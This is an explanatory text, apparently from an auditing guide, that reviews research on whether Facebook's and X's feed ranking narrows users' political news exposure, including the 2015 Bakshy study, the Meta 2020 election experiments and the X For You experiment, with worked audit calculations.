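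Measured shares also provide a check on the calculation. In their summary for Facebook's research site, Bakshy and colleagues report that cross-cutting links made up 23% of the links shared by liberals' friends, 22% of those that appeared on liberals' screens and 20% of those liberals clicked. For conservatives, the shares were 34%, 33% and 29%. The starting shares are one percentage point lower than those in the journal, but the total falls are similar.

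Counting friends would have given a different answer from counting the links they shared. Among friends who stated their politics, 20% of the median liberal's were conservative and 18% of the median conservative's were liberal. Yet conservatives' friends shared a much more mixed set of links than liberals' friends did, because liberals had fewer friends who shared news from the other side. An auditor who knows the politics of Nora's contacts therefore still has to look at what they post.

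Users also vary widely around these averages. For a quarter of users, fewer than 9% of the friends with stated politics were on the other side. A ranking system has few cross-cutting links to remove from their feeds, so it may look harmless in an average that includes them. The auditor should report the ranking's effect separately for people with mixed and one-sided pools.

Measuring only whether people saw at least one link from each side makes the ranking look almost neutral. Among people whose friends shared at least one link from each side, 99% saw at least one like-minded link and 96% saw at least one cross-cutting link. Over six months, a ranking system could hide most cross-cutting links and still show almost everyone at least one. The same measure shows a large gap in clicks. Among people who clicked on hard news, 87% opened at least one like-minded link and 54% opened at least one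 cross-cutting link.

### What the ranking figure covers

The 8% for liberals means that a cross-cutting link was 8% less likely to reach the screen than a like-minded one. Most links of both kinds never appeared, since 903 million is only 24% of 3.8 billion. If 25 of every 100 like-minded links appeared, then 23 of every 100 cross-cutting links did, so equal treatment would have shown liberals two more cross-cutting links per hundred, not eight. Zeynep Tufekci, a social media researcher, misread the figure when she wrote in Noema that the algorithm had removed one in 13 cross-cutting stories for liberals.

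The figure understates the effect of ranking because it counts a link as seen wherever it appeared in the feed, although links near the top get more clicks. In *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (Social Media Collective, 2015), Christian Sandvig read the supplement's chart as showing that a link at the top was 10–15% more likely to get a click than the same link in 40th place. Tufekci called the drop in clicks precipitous.

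Bakshy and colleagues adjusted the click figures for position, which is the right way to isolate users' choices. But if the ranking puts cross-cutting links lower on the screen, the clicks those links lose are counted in neither the effect of ranking nor the effect of choice. An auditor can recover this effect by weighting each link by the relative click rate of its position. Suppose Nora sees eight political links, four in each half of the screen, and links in the lower half get 60% as many clicks as those in the upper half. If the only two cross-cutting links are both in the lower half, their share falls from 25% by simple count to (2 × 0.6)/(4 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.2/6.4, or about 19%, when weighted.

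The effect of ranking also depends on how far people scroll. Someone who reads to the end of a feed sees everything their friends shared, whatever the order. Bakshy and colleagues included only people who logged in at least four days a week, so ranking may have had a larger effect on occasional visitors, who see less of what their friends shared.

The figures also don't show that Facebook demoted links *because* they were cross-cutting. Its ranking depended on, among other things, how much a user interacted with particular friends and clicked on particular websites. If Nora comments mostly on the posts of colleagues who share her politics, a system that ranks those colleagues' posts first will show her fewer cross-cutting links, even if it uses no information about politics. In a follow-up, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), Bakshy and colleagues listed the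 reason for the demotion as an open question. The answer affects the remedy, because if the ranking has no political rule to remove, the service can instead reduce the weight it gives to favourite friends.

### Who was in the study

In the version of the paper that *Science* put online in May 2015, the researchers wrote that they "conclusively establish" that, on average, individual choices on Facebook limit exposure to challenging content more than algorithms do. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, objected that the data came from an unusual group. According to the supplement, only 9% of adult American users stated their politics, and the researchers could place 46% of those on their scale, which leaves about 4% of users before removing those who logged in too rarely.

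People who announce their politics on a profile probably also treat political news differently from people who don't. A sample of 10 million doesn't correct for this, because adding more of the same people only makes the results more precise for that group. Dean Eckles, who had given feedback on the paper, commented on Hargittai's post that the main text did describe the users as people who reported their politics. Another commenter replied that the text still lacked the details needed to judge how far the results applied to others. The printed version dropped "conclusively" and limited the claim to "the population under study here".

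In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research*, Bakshy and colleagues defended studying only people who had declared their politics. They argued that many of the important questions about echo chambers and filter bubbles concern these people, and that the alternatives had faults. For example, inferring people's politics from their friendships would have covered more users but made it hard to measure how many of their friends were on the other side politically.

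They also said that 25% of active American adults had stated a usable position, which is much higher than 4%. The two figures may be compatible, because 10.1 million people would be a quarter of about 40 million active adults, whereas Sandvig put the number of Americans who had used Facebook at 200 million or more. Even among active adults, about 31% of men stated their politics, compared with 22% of women, and people who logged in more often were more likely to do so.

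In a preliminary analysis for the follow-up, people with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting links at every stage, so the shares in the table are probably too low for a typical user. These data cannot show whether the *reductions* would also differ for a typical user.

### Comparing ranking with choice

Some critics objected to comparing ranking with choice at all, so a better sample would not have ended the dispute. Sandvig argued that users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered, so the two happen in sequence and cannot be weighed against each other. Sandvig likened the comparison to a study of coal miners who smoke, where evidence that mining does them more harm would not be a defence of tobacco.

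Pariser was more favourable in a response that Gizmodo republished, calling the work "good science" and saying that the filter bubble effect was smaller than expected. But Pariser pointed out that the headline conclusion was wrong for liberals, for whom ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicks (8% compared with 6%). The conclusion holds when both sides are pooled. In Bakshy and colleagues' pooled figures, cross-cutting links made up 29.5% of what friends shared, 28.5% of what users saw and 24.9% of what they clicked, so clicks lowered the share by more than three times as many percentage points as ranking did.

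The formula estimates only each step's direct contribution during those six months. If the ranking had treated both kinds of link equally and nothing else had changed, about 22.9% of liberals' clicks would have been cross-cutting instead of 21.5%, and about 30.9% of conservatives' clicks instead of 29.8%.

Facebook's ranking learned from clicks, so measuring the effects of ranking and clicks separately does not divide responsibility between Facebook and its users. If conservatives click less on liberal websites, the system learns to rank those websites lower for them, and part of the 5% reduction from ranking results from their own choices. If a liberal's feed has favoured the same few websites for years, the ranking has partly shaped that person's clicking habit. Sandvig and Pariser both described this kind of feedback. To separate the two effects, an auditor would have to change the ranking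 for some people and see how their clicks changed.

Facebook can also change its ranking at any time, so a small effect in 2014 is weak evidence about later versions. Pariser noted that Facebook's video and its Trending feature became much more prominent during the six months of the study, and that nobody outside the company could repeat the analysis without its permission.

The friends stage raises a similar problem because Facebook suggests whom to befriend. Messing accepted in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the 2015 wording about individual choice had ignored the possible influence of those suggestions. The 61% reduction that comes through liberals' friends is therefore not purely due to friendships people would have formed anyway.

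### The same stages for 208 million users

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar design to 208 million American users around the 2020 election. The study was part of a partnership between outside academics and Facebook's owner, Meta. Facebook's software predicted each user's politics, so the researchers could include people who had never stated any. This largely removed the problem of the 4%, but the results depend on how accurate the predictions were.

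Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, describes the method. The researchers tracked 640,000 political news articles from 35,000 websites between September 2020 and February 2021, all of which people had shared more than 100 times. For each article they counted three audiences:

- the potential audience, meaning everyone whose feed could have shown the article;
- the exposed audience, who saw a post linking to it;
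- the engaged audience, who clicked, liked, reacted, commented or reshared.

Comparing the potential audience with the exposed audience tests the effect of ranking, as in the 2015 study. The last stage is less comparable with that study, because people like and reshare what they approve of but may click on an article out of curiosity or annoyance.

The main measure also changed, from the cross-cutting share to the segregation index. Counted by website, the index for what people saw was around 0.35. González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was high, and that it rose from the people who could have seen the news to those who saw it, and again to those who engaged with it. They also found a large set of news sources that only conservatives read, with no equivalent among liberals. These findings cover only posts linking to political news, which made up 3.9% of what Facebook users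 saw.

### Whether segregation rises after ranking

Messing disputed the finding about ranking in a letter to *Science*, which the journal printed with a reply from González-Bailón and Lazer as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). The argument depends on whether segregation is counted by site or by article. Segregation rose after ranking when counted by site, but Messing wrote that counting by article showed no meaningful difference.

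A ranking system can produce that pattern without making anyone's reading more partisan. Suppose each conservative's pool holds one link to a conservative newspaper and one to a conservative YouTube video, and each liberal's pool holds the liberal equivalents. No article or video has an audience from both sides, so the index by article is 1. The index by site is 0.5, because YouTube's potential audience is evenly mixed. Now suppose the ranking drops all the YouTube links, perhaps because they load slowly. The index by site rises to 1, while the index by article stays at 1.

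Messing suggested in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that something like this may have happened, with links to mixed sites such as YouTube, Reddit and Yahoo scoring poorly in Facebook's ranking, but had no direct evidence for it. The case for counting by article doesn't depend on this explanation. González-Bailón and colleagues had themselves written that counting by site probably understates segregation.

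In their reply, González-Bailón and Lazer pointed to parts of the data where segregation did change, even when measured by article. Messing's letter had mentioned most of these but treated them as minor.

| Articles counted | Messing's reading | González-Bailón and Lazer's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by users | Traces of a rise after ranking | A substantial and statistically significant rise |
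| Shared by pages | Traces of a rise | A substantial and statistically significant rise |
| Shared in groups | No rise | A very large and significant fall |
| Seen by politically engaged users | Traces of a rise | A significant rise for most of the period |

Pages are the public profiles of organisations and public figures, and groups are forums that users join. The fall for groups cancels out the rises for users and pages, so the total looks flat. González-Bailón and Lazer said it was unclear why the figure fell for groups but rose for users and pages.

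They also argued that Messing had overlooked a different measure, the distribution of articles' audience scores, which run from −1 for an entirely liberal audience to +1 for an entirely conservative one. After ranking, more of the scores lay near the two ends, and the cluster of articles with almost entirely conservative audiences grew. This was true by article as well as by site. The scores can shift this way while the segregation index stays flat, because the index gives most weight to articles with large audiences. If each article counts once, many little-read articles can change the distribution with little effect on the index.

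Messing also cited the chronological-feed experiment from the same project as evidence that ranking did not increase like-minded political content. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the experiment compared two ways of ordering the feeds of about 23,000 people and was not designed to compare what people saw with everything they could have seen.

### Why links from users are the closest test

For an audit of social link ranking, the row for links shared by users matters most, because only these links come mainly through personal connections. A page is usually an organisation, and a post in a group can come from a stranger. The 2015 study also covered only links from friends. For these links, both studies found that ranking narrowed what people saw. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* describes the rise as small but real, and more or less consistent with the 2015 result.

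Friends' links also start out less segregated than links from pages and groups. In Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, Lazer suggested that this is because people keep friends they disagree with but choose pages and groups that match their preferences. An auditor who combines the three sources may blame Nora's friends for segregation that comes from the pages she follows, or miss a rise in her friends' links because the groups she belongs to offset it.

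Even so, this does not directly test ranking by the number of contacts who shared a link. Facebook's system combined many signals, and a simple count could narrow a feed much more, as in the ten-contact example. The published letters also do not report the size of the rise in users' links, so an auditor cannot use them to set an expected effect.

The finding about politically engaged users is relevant to the older dispute about the 4%. People who state their politics on a profile are probably more engaged than average. If ranking has a clearer effect on engaged users, the 2015 study may have overstated its effect on everyone else. That would weaken the suspicion that the unusual sample made Facebook's ranking look better than it was.

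The segregation index can also stay the same when the cross-cutting share changes. According to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, ranking in 2020 seems to have moved both sides' feeds towards liberal content, so that conservatives saw more cross-cutting news than their friends had shared. Suppose ranking cuts conservative articles from 24% to 20% of what liberals see, and from 65% to 61% of what conservatives see. The gap between the two sides stays at 41 points, even though liberals' feeds have become narrower and the liberal share of conservatives' feeds has risen from 35% to 39%.

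Messing guessed that Facebook demoted conservative links because they more often broke its rules or came close to doing so. If so, some of the narrowing for liberals is a loss of misinformation, and the auditor has to decide beforehand whether to count that as a failure.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Political news on Facebook was highly segregated in 2020, and counting by site hides part of that segregation. Ranking increased segregation at least slightly in links from users and pages, but not in links from groups. Facebook's suggestions of friends, pages and groups may have shaped the pools before any ranking. The two sides disagree about whether the increases are large and general enough to justify saying that ranking increases segregation. González-Bailón and Lazer added that Facebook had since put more material chosen only by the algorithm into feeds, so a new study could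 find something different.

### Estimating a feed of friends' links alone

More recent work scores articles by their content, which avoids the problem of the unicorns. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate several thousand articles on a political scale from left to right. A language model trained on those ratings then scored about a million articles that 100 American outlets had published in 2019. Facebook data showed how often people of different politics had seen, clicked and shared the articles.

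The researchers subtracted the average slant of Democrats' articles from that of Republicans' articles, then divided by 5, the length of the scale. The result was 0.16 for articles people clicked and 0.13 for articles on their screens. Before rounding, the gap on screen is 83% of the gap in clicks, so most of the difference between the two parties' reading was already in what Facebook showed them. When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average score, the figure for clicks fell to 0.10, which supports Messing's case for counting by article.

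What people saw depended on their friends, pages and groups, and on ranking. To estimate the part that friends played, Braghieri and colleagues calculated what people would see if the feed contained only what their friends shared. Suppose, as an invented example, that conservatives' friends are 60% conservative, 20% moderate and 20% liberal, and liberals' friends are the reverse. If conservatives, moderates and liberals share articles with average scores of +1, 0 and −1, conservatives would see an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 and liberals would see −0.4. The gap is 0.8, or 0.16 after dividing by 5.

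With real data on friendships from the 2015 study and on sharing from 2019, this calculation produced 60% of the actual gap in what people saw. The researchers treat 60% as a minimum. They could not observe which friends' posts reached whom, and they assumed that people with one-sided networks have friends who share material at least as partisan as the average for their group. They describe the calculation as a back-of-the-envelope benchmark, not a causal estimate.

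An auditor without access to ranking logs could make the same calculation from friendship and sharing records. The other 40% also includes the effect of the pages and groups people follow, so it doesn't measure the effect of ranking. Ranking could even have made the gap smaller than those sources alone would have.

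## Field experiments that change the feed

All of these estimates start from records of the feeds people actually had, so they can't show what Nora would see or click if the service ranked her links differently. If it showed her more links from the other side, she might open them as readily as any others, ignore them, or put her phone away sooner.

A randomised experiment changes the feed for some people and not for others. Because chance decides who is in which group, any later difference too large to be luck comes from the change. That difference includes the effects of people's reactions, such as scrolling less or following new accounts, and of the ranking's response to those reactions. A stage-by-stage comparison leaves both out. But an experiment measures only the total effect of one particular change, and can't show how much of it came from the ranking and how much from people's reactions.

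Researchers can change the candidate pool, the ranking, or the social signal (the service's record of who shared an item), and the main experiments differ in which of these they changed.

| Experiment | Part changed | The change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook without reshares, 2020 | Pool and social signal | Posts that someone had passed on never appeared |
| Facebook and Instagram in chronological order, 2020 | Ranking | The newest posts came first |
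| Facebook with fewer like-minded sources, 2020 | Ranking | Friends, pages and groups on the user's own side moved down |
| New outlets on Facebook, 2018 | Pool | Users received offers to subscribe to liberal or conservative outlets |
| For You or Following on X, 2023 | Ranking and pool | For You ranks posts and adds out-of-network ones, while Following does neither |

The three experiments from 2020 were part of the same partnership with Meta as González-Bailón and colleagues' study of 208 million users. Each lasted three months around the presidential election. Iyer reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation to take part and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed.

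In all three, "like-minded" and "cross-cutting" describe the friend, page or group that posted an item, based on Facebook's estimate of their politics. A holiday photo from a friend who shares Nora's politics therefore counts as like-minded.

### Removing what people passed on

The closest test of social link ranking is an experiment that removed reshares, which are existing Facebook posts that someone passes on. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a feed without reshares from friends, groups or pages. About 23,000 people took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

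| Part of what participants saw | Normal feed | Feed without reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Moderate or mixed sources | 22.6% | 26.2% |

Reshares slightly increased the proportions of the feed that came from like-minded and cross-cutting sources, and reduced the proportion from moderate ones. Among the sources that weren't moderate, cross-cutting ones supplied 27.8% of the content both with reshares (20.7/74.4) and without them (19.7/70.8), so the balance between like-minded and cross-cutting sources stayed the same.

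Removing reshares had a much larger effect on how much news people saw. It cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Participants also became worse at recognising recent news events, although this loss was no longer clear once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Guess told the political scientist Matt Grossmann that the loss occurred because most of the political news in people's feeds arrives through reshares, which carry more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

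Links shared by contacts seem to increase the variety of news in a person's feed. This fits the 2012 Facebook experiment, in which friends' links brought users pages they would otherwise have missed.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of contacts, though. Friends' share of the feed fell by ten percentage points, while groups' share rose by eight and pages' by two. Links from groups and pages were more segregated than friends' links in 2020, so the replacements may have offset some of the benefit of removing one-sided reshares.

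Removing reshares is also different from changing how they are ranked. If six of Nora's contacts reshare the same article, the experiment hides all six posts, but a service that stopped counting sharers would keep the article in her pool and might rank it lower. A direct test would keep all 200 links in the pool and randomly assign users to rankings that do or don't count sharers.

The surveys found no significant effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Iyer lists trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate and support for political violence among the unaffected measures.

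### Putting the newest posts first

The second experiment changed the order of the feed but left the pool largely the same. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal ranked feed. About 23,000 of the participants were on Facebook.

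Whether Facebook's ranking appears to have narrowed what users saw depends on which row of this table the auditor chooses. The third and fourth rows follow from the first two.

| Measure on Facebook | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources, as part of everything seen | 48.1% | 53.7% | Narrower |
| Cross-cutting sources, as part of everything seen | 18.7% | 20.7% | Wider |
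| Cross-cutting sources, as part of those with a side | 28.0% | 27.8% | Almost none |
| All other sources, as part of everything seen | 33.2% | 25.6% | Less from the middle |

Ranking raised the like-minded and cross-cutting shares of the feed by about a tenth each and lowered everyone else's share. The ranking would therefore fail an audit if the auditor had chosen in advance to measure the like-minded share, but pass if the auditor had chosen the cross-cutting share.

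Restricting the measure to politics changes the result again. Messing noted in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* that the ranked feed showed people a smaller amount of like-minded political content than the chronological one, probably in part because it showed them less politics overall. Political content made up 13.5% of what participants saw on Facebook, and chronological order raised that share by 15.2%, to about 15.6%.

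Other kinds of content changed more. Chronological order raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from a base of 2.6%, and lowered the share of uncivil content by 43%, from a base of 3.2%. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22.1% and uncivil content did not fall. An auditor can't assume a ranking change will affect two services in the same way, even when one company runs both.

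These percentages also hide a change in volume. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day on the service than the average American monthly user, while people with the chronological feed spent only 37% more. That is a fall of about 21%, since 1.37/1.73 is 0.79. If the number of posts people saw fell in step, then for every 100 posts in the ranked feed there were 79 in the chronological one:

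- about 38 from like-minded sources, down from 54;
- about 15 from cross-cutting sources, down from 21;
- about 26 from everyone else, the same as before.

By this rough count, chronological order reduced the number of posts people saw from both sides and added none from the middle. The people who left may also have found material elsewhere. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose by 36% and time on YouTube by 20%, which a record of one service's feed would not show.

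Again, the researchers detected no significant change in political knowledge, issue polarisation (disagreement over policy) or affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one).

### Moving like-minded sources down

The previous two experiments changed the political mix only as a side effect, but Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) set out to change it in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Facebook's software scored each friend, page and group from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). In the treatment group, conservatives' feeds demoted everything from sources scoring 0.6 or more, and liberals' feeds demoted everything from sources scoring 0.4 or less. The researchers used the strongest demotion they could without leaving some people with an almost empty feed. Their final sample had 23,377 users.

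Demoting like-minded sources cut their share of what people saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. Cross-cutting sources gained 7.2 of the 17.5 percentage points this freed, rising from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources in the middle gained the other 10.3, rising from 25.6% to 35.9%. Cross-cutting sources would have gained a similar amount, 7.8 points, if the two groups had split the freed share in proportion to their original shares. A demotion can only bring up other posts already available to a user, so it will increase exposure to cross-cutting sources more for a user who has some contacts who disagree with them.

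In daily terms, the average participant saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143, and roughly 71 from cross-cutting sources instead of 55.

The experiment also gives some evidence about the feedback between ranking and clicks that Sandvig and Pariser had raised about the 2015 study. People shown fewer like-minded posts clicked on, liked, commented on and reshared fewer of them in total, but they were more likely to engage with each one they did see and slightly less likely to engage with each cross-cutting post. Nyhan and colleagues read this as a sign that changing the algorithm cannot fully overcome people's tendency to seek out material they agree with.

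The pattern could also have arisen without any change in people's tastes. The like-minded posts that still appeared despite the demotion were presumably those the ranking had scored highest, so they may have been more appealing than the ones that disappeared. The additional cross-cutting posts had previously ranked too low to appear, so they may have been less appealing. An auditor could check this by comparing how often the two groups engaged with the *same* posts.

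The estimated effects on attitudes were close to zero. The researchers had chosen eight main measures in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 of zero. None of 272 subgroup comparisons was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

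In the same paper's data on all American Facebook users, the median user received 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones, and about a fifth of users received more than 75% from like-minded sources. Yet political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%. A change that affects a third of the like-minded posts in a feed may therefore affect very few political posts.

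### Offering outlets from the other side

A service can also widen a feed by adding sources to the pool, but the ranking still determines how much of the added material appears. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a test of this on Facebook in 2018. After a survey, one group of participants saw buttons to subscribe to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *Slate*, another saw buttons for four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and the *National Review*, and a control group received no offer. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Facebook's ordinary ranking then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

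The study began with 37,494 people, of whom 17,635 answered a second survey about two months later. A browser extension recorded the feeds and web visits of 1,835 participants.

People who had subscribed to outlets from the other side saw substantially fewer posts from those outlets than people who had subscribed to outlets from their own side saw from theirs. An outlet publishes the same posts for all its subscribers, so the difference arose after the posts entered the pool. Levy interprets the difference as evidence of a filter bubble, which probably arises because Facebook's algorithm is meant to match news to each person's behaviour and apparent interests.

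That interpretation is plausible, and the result agrees with the 2015 finding that ranking disadvantaged cross-cutting links from friends. However, the experiment randomized which outlets people were offered, not how Facebook ranked them, so part of the gap may come from subscribers' own clicks, as in the 2015 study. The experiment also concerned outlets, so it provides no direct evidence about links that reach Nora because her friends shared them.

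Even after this filtering, the offers changed what people read. Over the following two weeks, the political slant of the news sites the two offer groups visited differed by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. Since participants could ignore the posts, this suggests many people will read news from the other side when it is easy to reach.

Levy found no effect on political opinions, but affective polarisation was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people who received offers from the other side than among those who received offers from their own. Among people who subscribed because of the offer, it was 0.06 lower. The 0.06 reduction equals a gap about one degree smaller between feelings towards the two parties, on a scale of 0 to 100 degrees of warmth. That gap grew by between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees in the United States from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents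 are counted.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

The Facebook experiments removed or weakened a ranking that people had used for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of switching a ranking on. They recruited American X users through the survey company YouGov in summer 2023 and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked For You feed or the Following feed, for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using For You and 24% Following, so some people changed feeds and others kept the one they had. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

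The team worked without X's cooperation. In the final survey, about 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed most or all of the time. Several hundred installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| Kind of post | Following | For You |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
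| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in For You also had far more likes, an average of 13,212 compared with 2,781.

Whether this counts as narrowing depends on the user and the measure. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share rose from 5.4% in Following to 9.3% in For You, so their political mix widened. For Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Morosini and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI agents a year later. Among activists, however, For You favoured those on the user's own side for both groups. The clearest change by type of source is that news organisations lost more than half of their places.

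As with the AI agents, this comparison can't separate ranking from the addition of out-of-network posts.

The attitude results depended on the direction of the switch. Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on Following, those who moved to For You ended up with more conservative views than those who stayed:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
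- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small for a firm comparison with Democrats. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change.

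For people who started on For You, switching to Following had no significant effect on any of these views. If turning the ranking off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the index would have changed by about −0.12. It changed by +0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so the sample was large enough to rule out a full reversal.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Among people who started on Following and let the researchers see their lists, 11.7% of those who moved to For You ended up following a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. With these new follows, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who moved from For You to Following kept the accounts they already followed, so turning off the ranking left in place a set of accounts that the ranking had helped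 to build. This may also explain why the chronological feed on Facebook had no detectable effect on attitudes.

The weak point of this explanation is that people had chosen their original feed. Those on Following were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The results held when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other, but the groups may have differed in ways the surveys did not record, such as how much people like to control what they see. A stronger test would switch one group of people from Following to For You, then switch a random half of them back.

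### Length, timing and emergency changes

Guess acknowledged in the interview with Grossmann that three months is short compared with the decade or more that some people had used Facebook. Small effects could also add up over years. Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* cites a review by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, who argued that the data were too noisy to detect such effects.

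Nyhan and colleagues have a partial reply. If years of use had fixed people's attitudes, newer users should have responded more to the change, but the researchers found no sign that they did. Attitudes can also change in less than three months. Some changed within seven weeks on X, and in the browser-extension experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, reordering hostile political posts changed feelings towards the other party within about a week. But neither study tested the same change as the Facebook experiments, and a short experiment can still miss effects that build up slowly.

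Results from a quieter year or another country could also differ from those found during the 2020 election. People hear about a presidential race from television, friends and campaigns, so one feed makes less difference, and many have already chosen a side. Facebook has also changed since then. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to the other pages in the study rose.

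A more serious objection is that the control group's ranked feed contained unusually little news from untrustworthy outlets. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking around the election, which it called "break-glass" measures. The chronological-feed paper did not report them. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

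An auditor can estimate how much this matters. If the emergency changes lowered the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed's share would have been 1/0.76, or 1.32, times as high without them. The chronological feed would then have shown 1.688/1.32 = 1.28 times as much untrustworthy content as the ranked feed, or 28% more instead of 69% more. To account for the whole difference, the changes would have had to cut the ranked feed's share by about 41%.

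This is only a rough guide because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, so it covered only about the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks. They note that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the true effect. They did not measure like-minded or cross-cutting sources, but they suggest that the results for those sources may have changed too if people who see more misinformation also see more partisan news.

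The emergency changes are less of a problem for the other two Facebook experiments, because both groups in each experiment had the ranked feed and so received the changes. The changes could still have reduced the difference between the groups, for example by removing viral posts that the feed without reshares would have left out anyway.

Bagchi and colleagues object that the ranking changed while the experiment was running. They acknowledge that Guess and colleagues had warned that another ranking system might give different results, but that warning concerns applying the findings elsewhere. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* also criticizes the reliance on Meta's own software to classify content, which affects the like-minded and cross-cutting figures too. The terms of the partnership gave the academics the final say on the analysis and prevented Meta from blocking publication, but they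 didn't oblige Meta to keep the ranking fixed. An auditor who works with a company should ask for a dated log of every ranking change during the test.

### Effects that pass between users

All these experiments assigned people individually. If Nora has a chronological feed but her contacts still have ranked ones, ranking still affects what they read and therefore what they share with her. Iyer lists this as one possible reason the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes.

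Suppose a ranking hides one in ten cross-cutting links from every user, and a link has to pass through three feeds to reach Nora: Omar's, Priya's and her own. With ranking on in all three, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of those links reach her, so she loses 27%. An experiment that turns off ranking for Nora alone restores only the links hidden at the last step, so it would measure a loss of 10%, even though turning ranking off for everyone would recover 27%.

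The experiment can also underestimate how much removing reshares affects what people know. If only Nora loses reshares, she still learns some news from contacts who saw it in reshares and write about it in their own words. If nobody had reshares, some of that news might never reach her circle.

One solution is to assign everyone in a cluster of connected people to the same feed. The auditor then needs many more users, because people in the same cluster resemble one another. By the formula used earlier for links from the same person, clusters of 100 people with a correlation of 0.05 between members multiply the required sample by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six. Most people will still have some contacts outside their cluster, so the test will measure only part of the effect.

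### What an auditor can infer from unchanged attitudes

When a company responds to a finding of narrowing by citing these experiments, the auditor should check whether the cited result concerns exposure or attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues cut exposure to like-minded sources by a third and found no measurable effect on attitudes. Attitudes can therefore stay the same even when what people see changes a lot, so unchanged attitudes cannot show that a feed was varied to begin with. Messing, who doubts that Facebook's ranking creates much of a filter bubble, still said Meta was wrong to present the findings as clearing the company.

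Changed attitudes do not prove narrowing either. On X, the views of Republicans and independents shifted even though the conservative share of political posts in their feeds rose by less than two percentage points. The kind of source may have mattered more, since activists had replaced many of the news organisations.

A null result gives an auditor an upper limit on how far one change moved attitudes, among those users and over that period. The limit of 0.12 standard deviations in the like-minded experiment is low enough to contradict claims that Facebook's ranking was rapidly polarising its users in late 2020. It would not exclude an effect as small as the 0.03 that Levy found, although the researchers calculated that their sample could detect a change of 0.019 in affective polarisation.

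Most audits will be too small to set a useful upper limit on the size of any effect on attitudes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, an auditor needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each. The fall in like-minded sources on Facebook was 0.77 standard deviations, so 27 people in each group would be enough to detect it. Detecting an effect on attitudes of 0.03 would take about 17,400 in each group, or fewer if the auditor surveys people beforehand and adjusts for their earlier answers. With 500 people in each group, an auditor can measure a large change in exposure well, but would learn very little about attitudes from finding no change in them.

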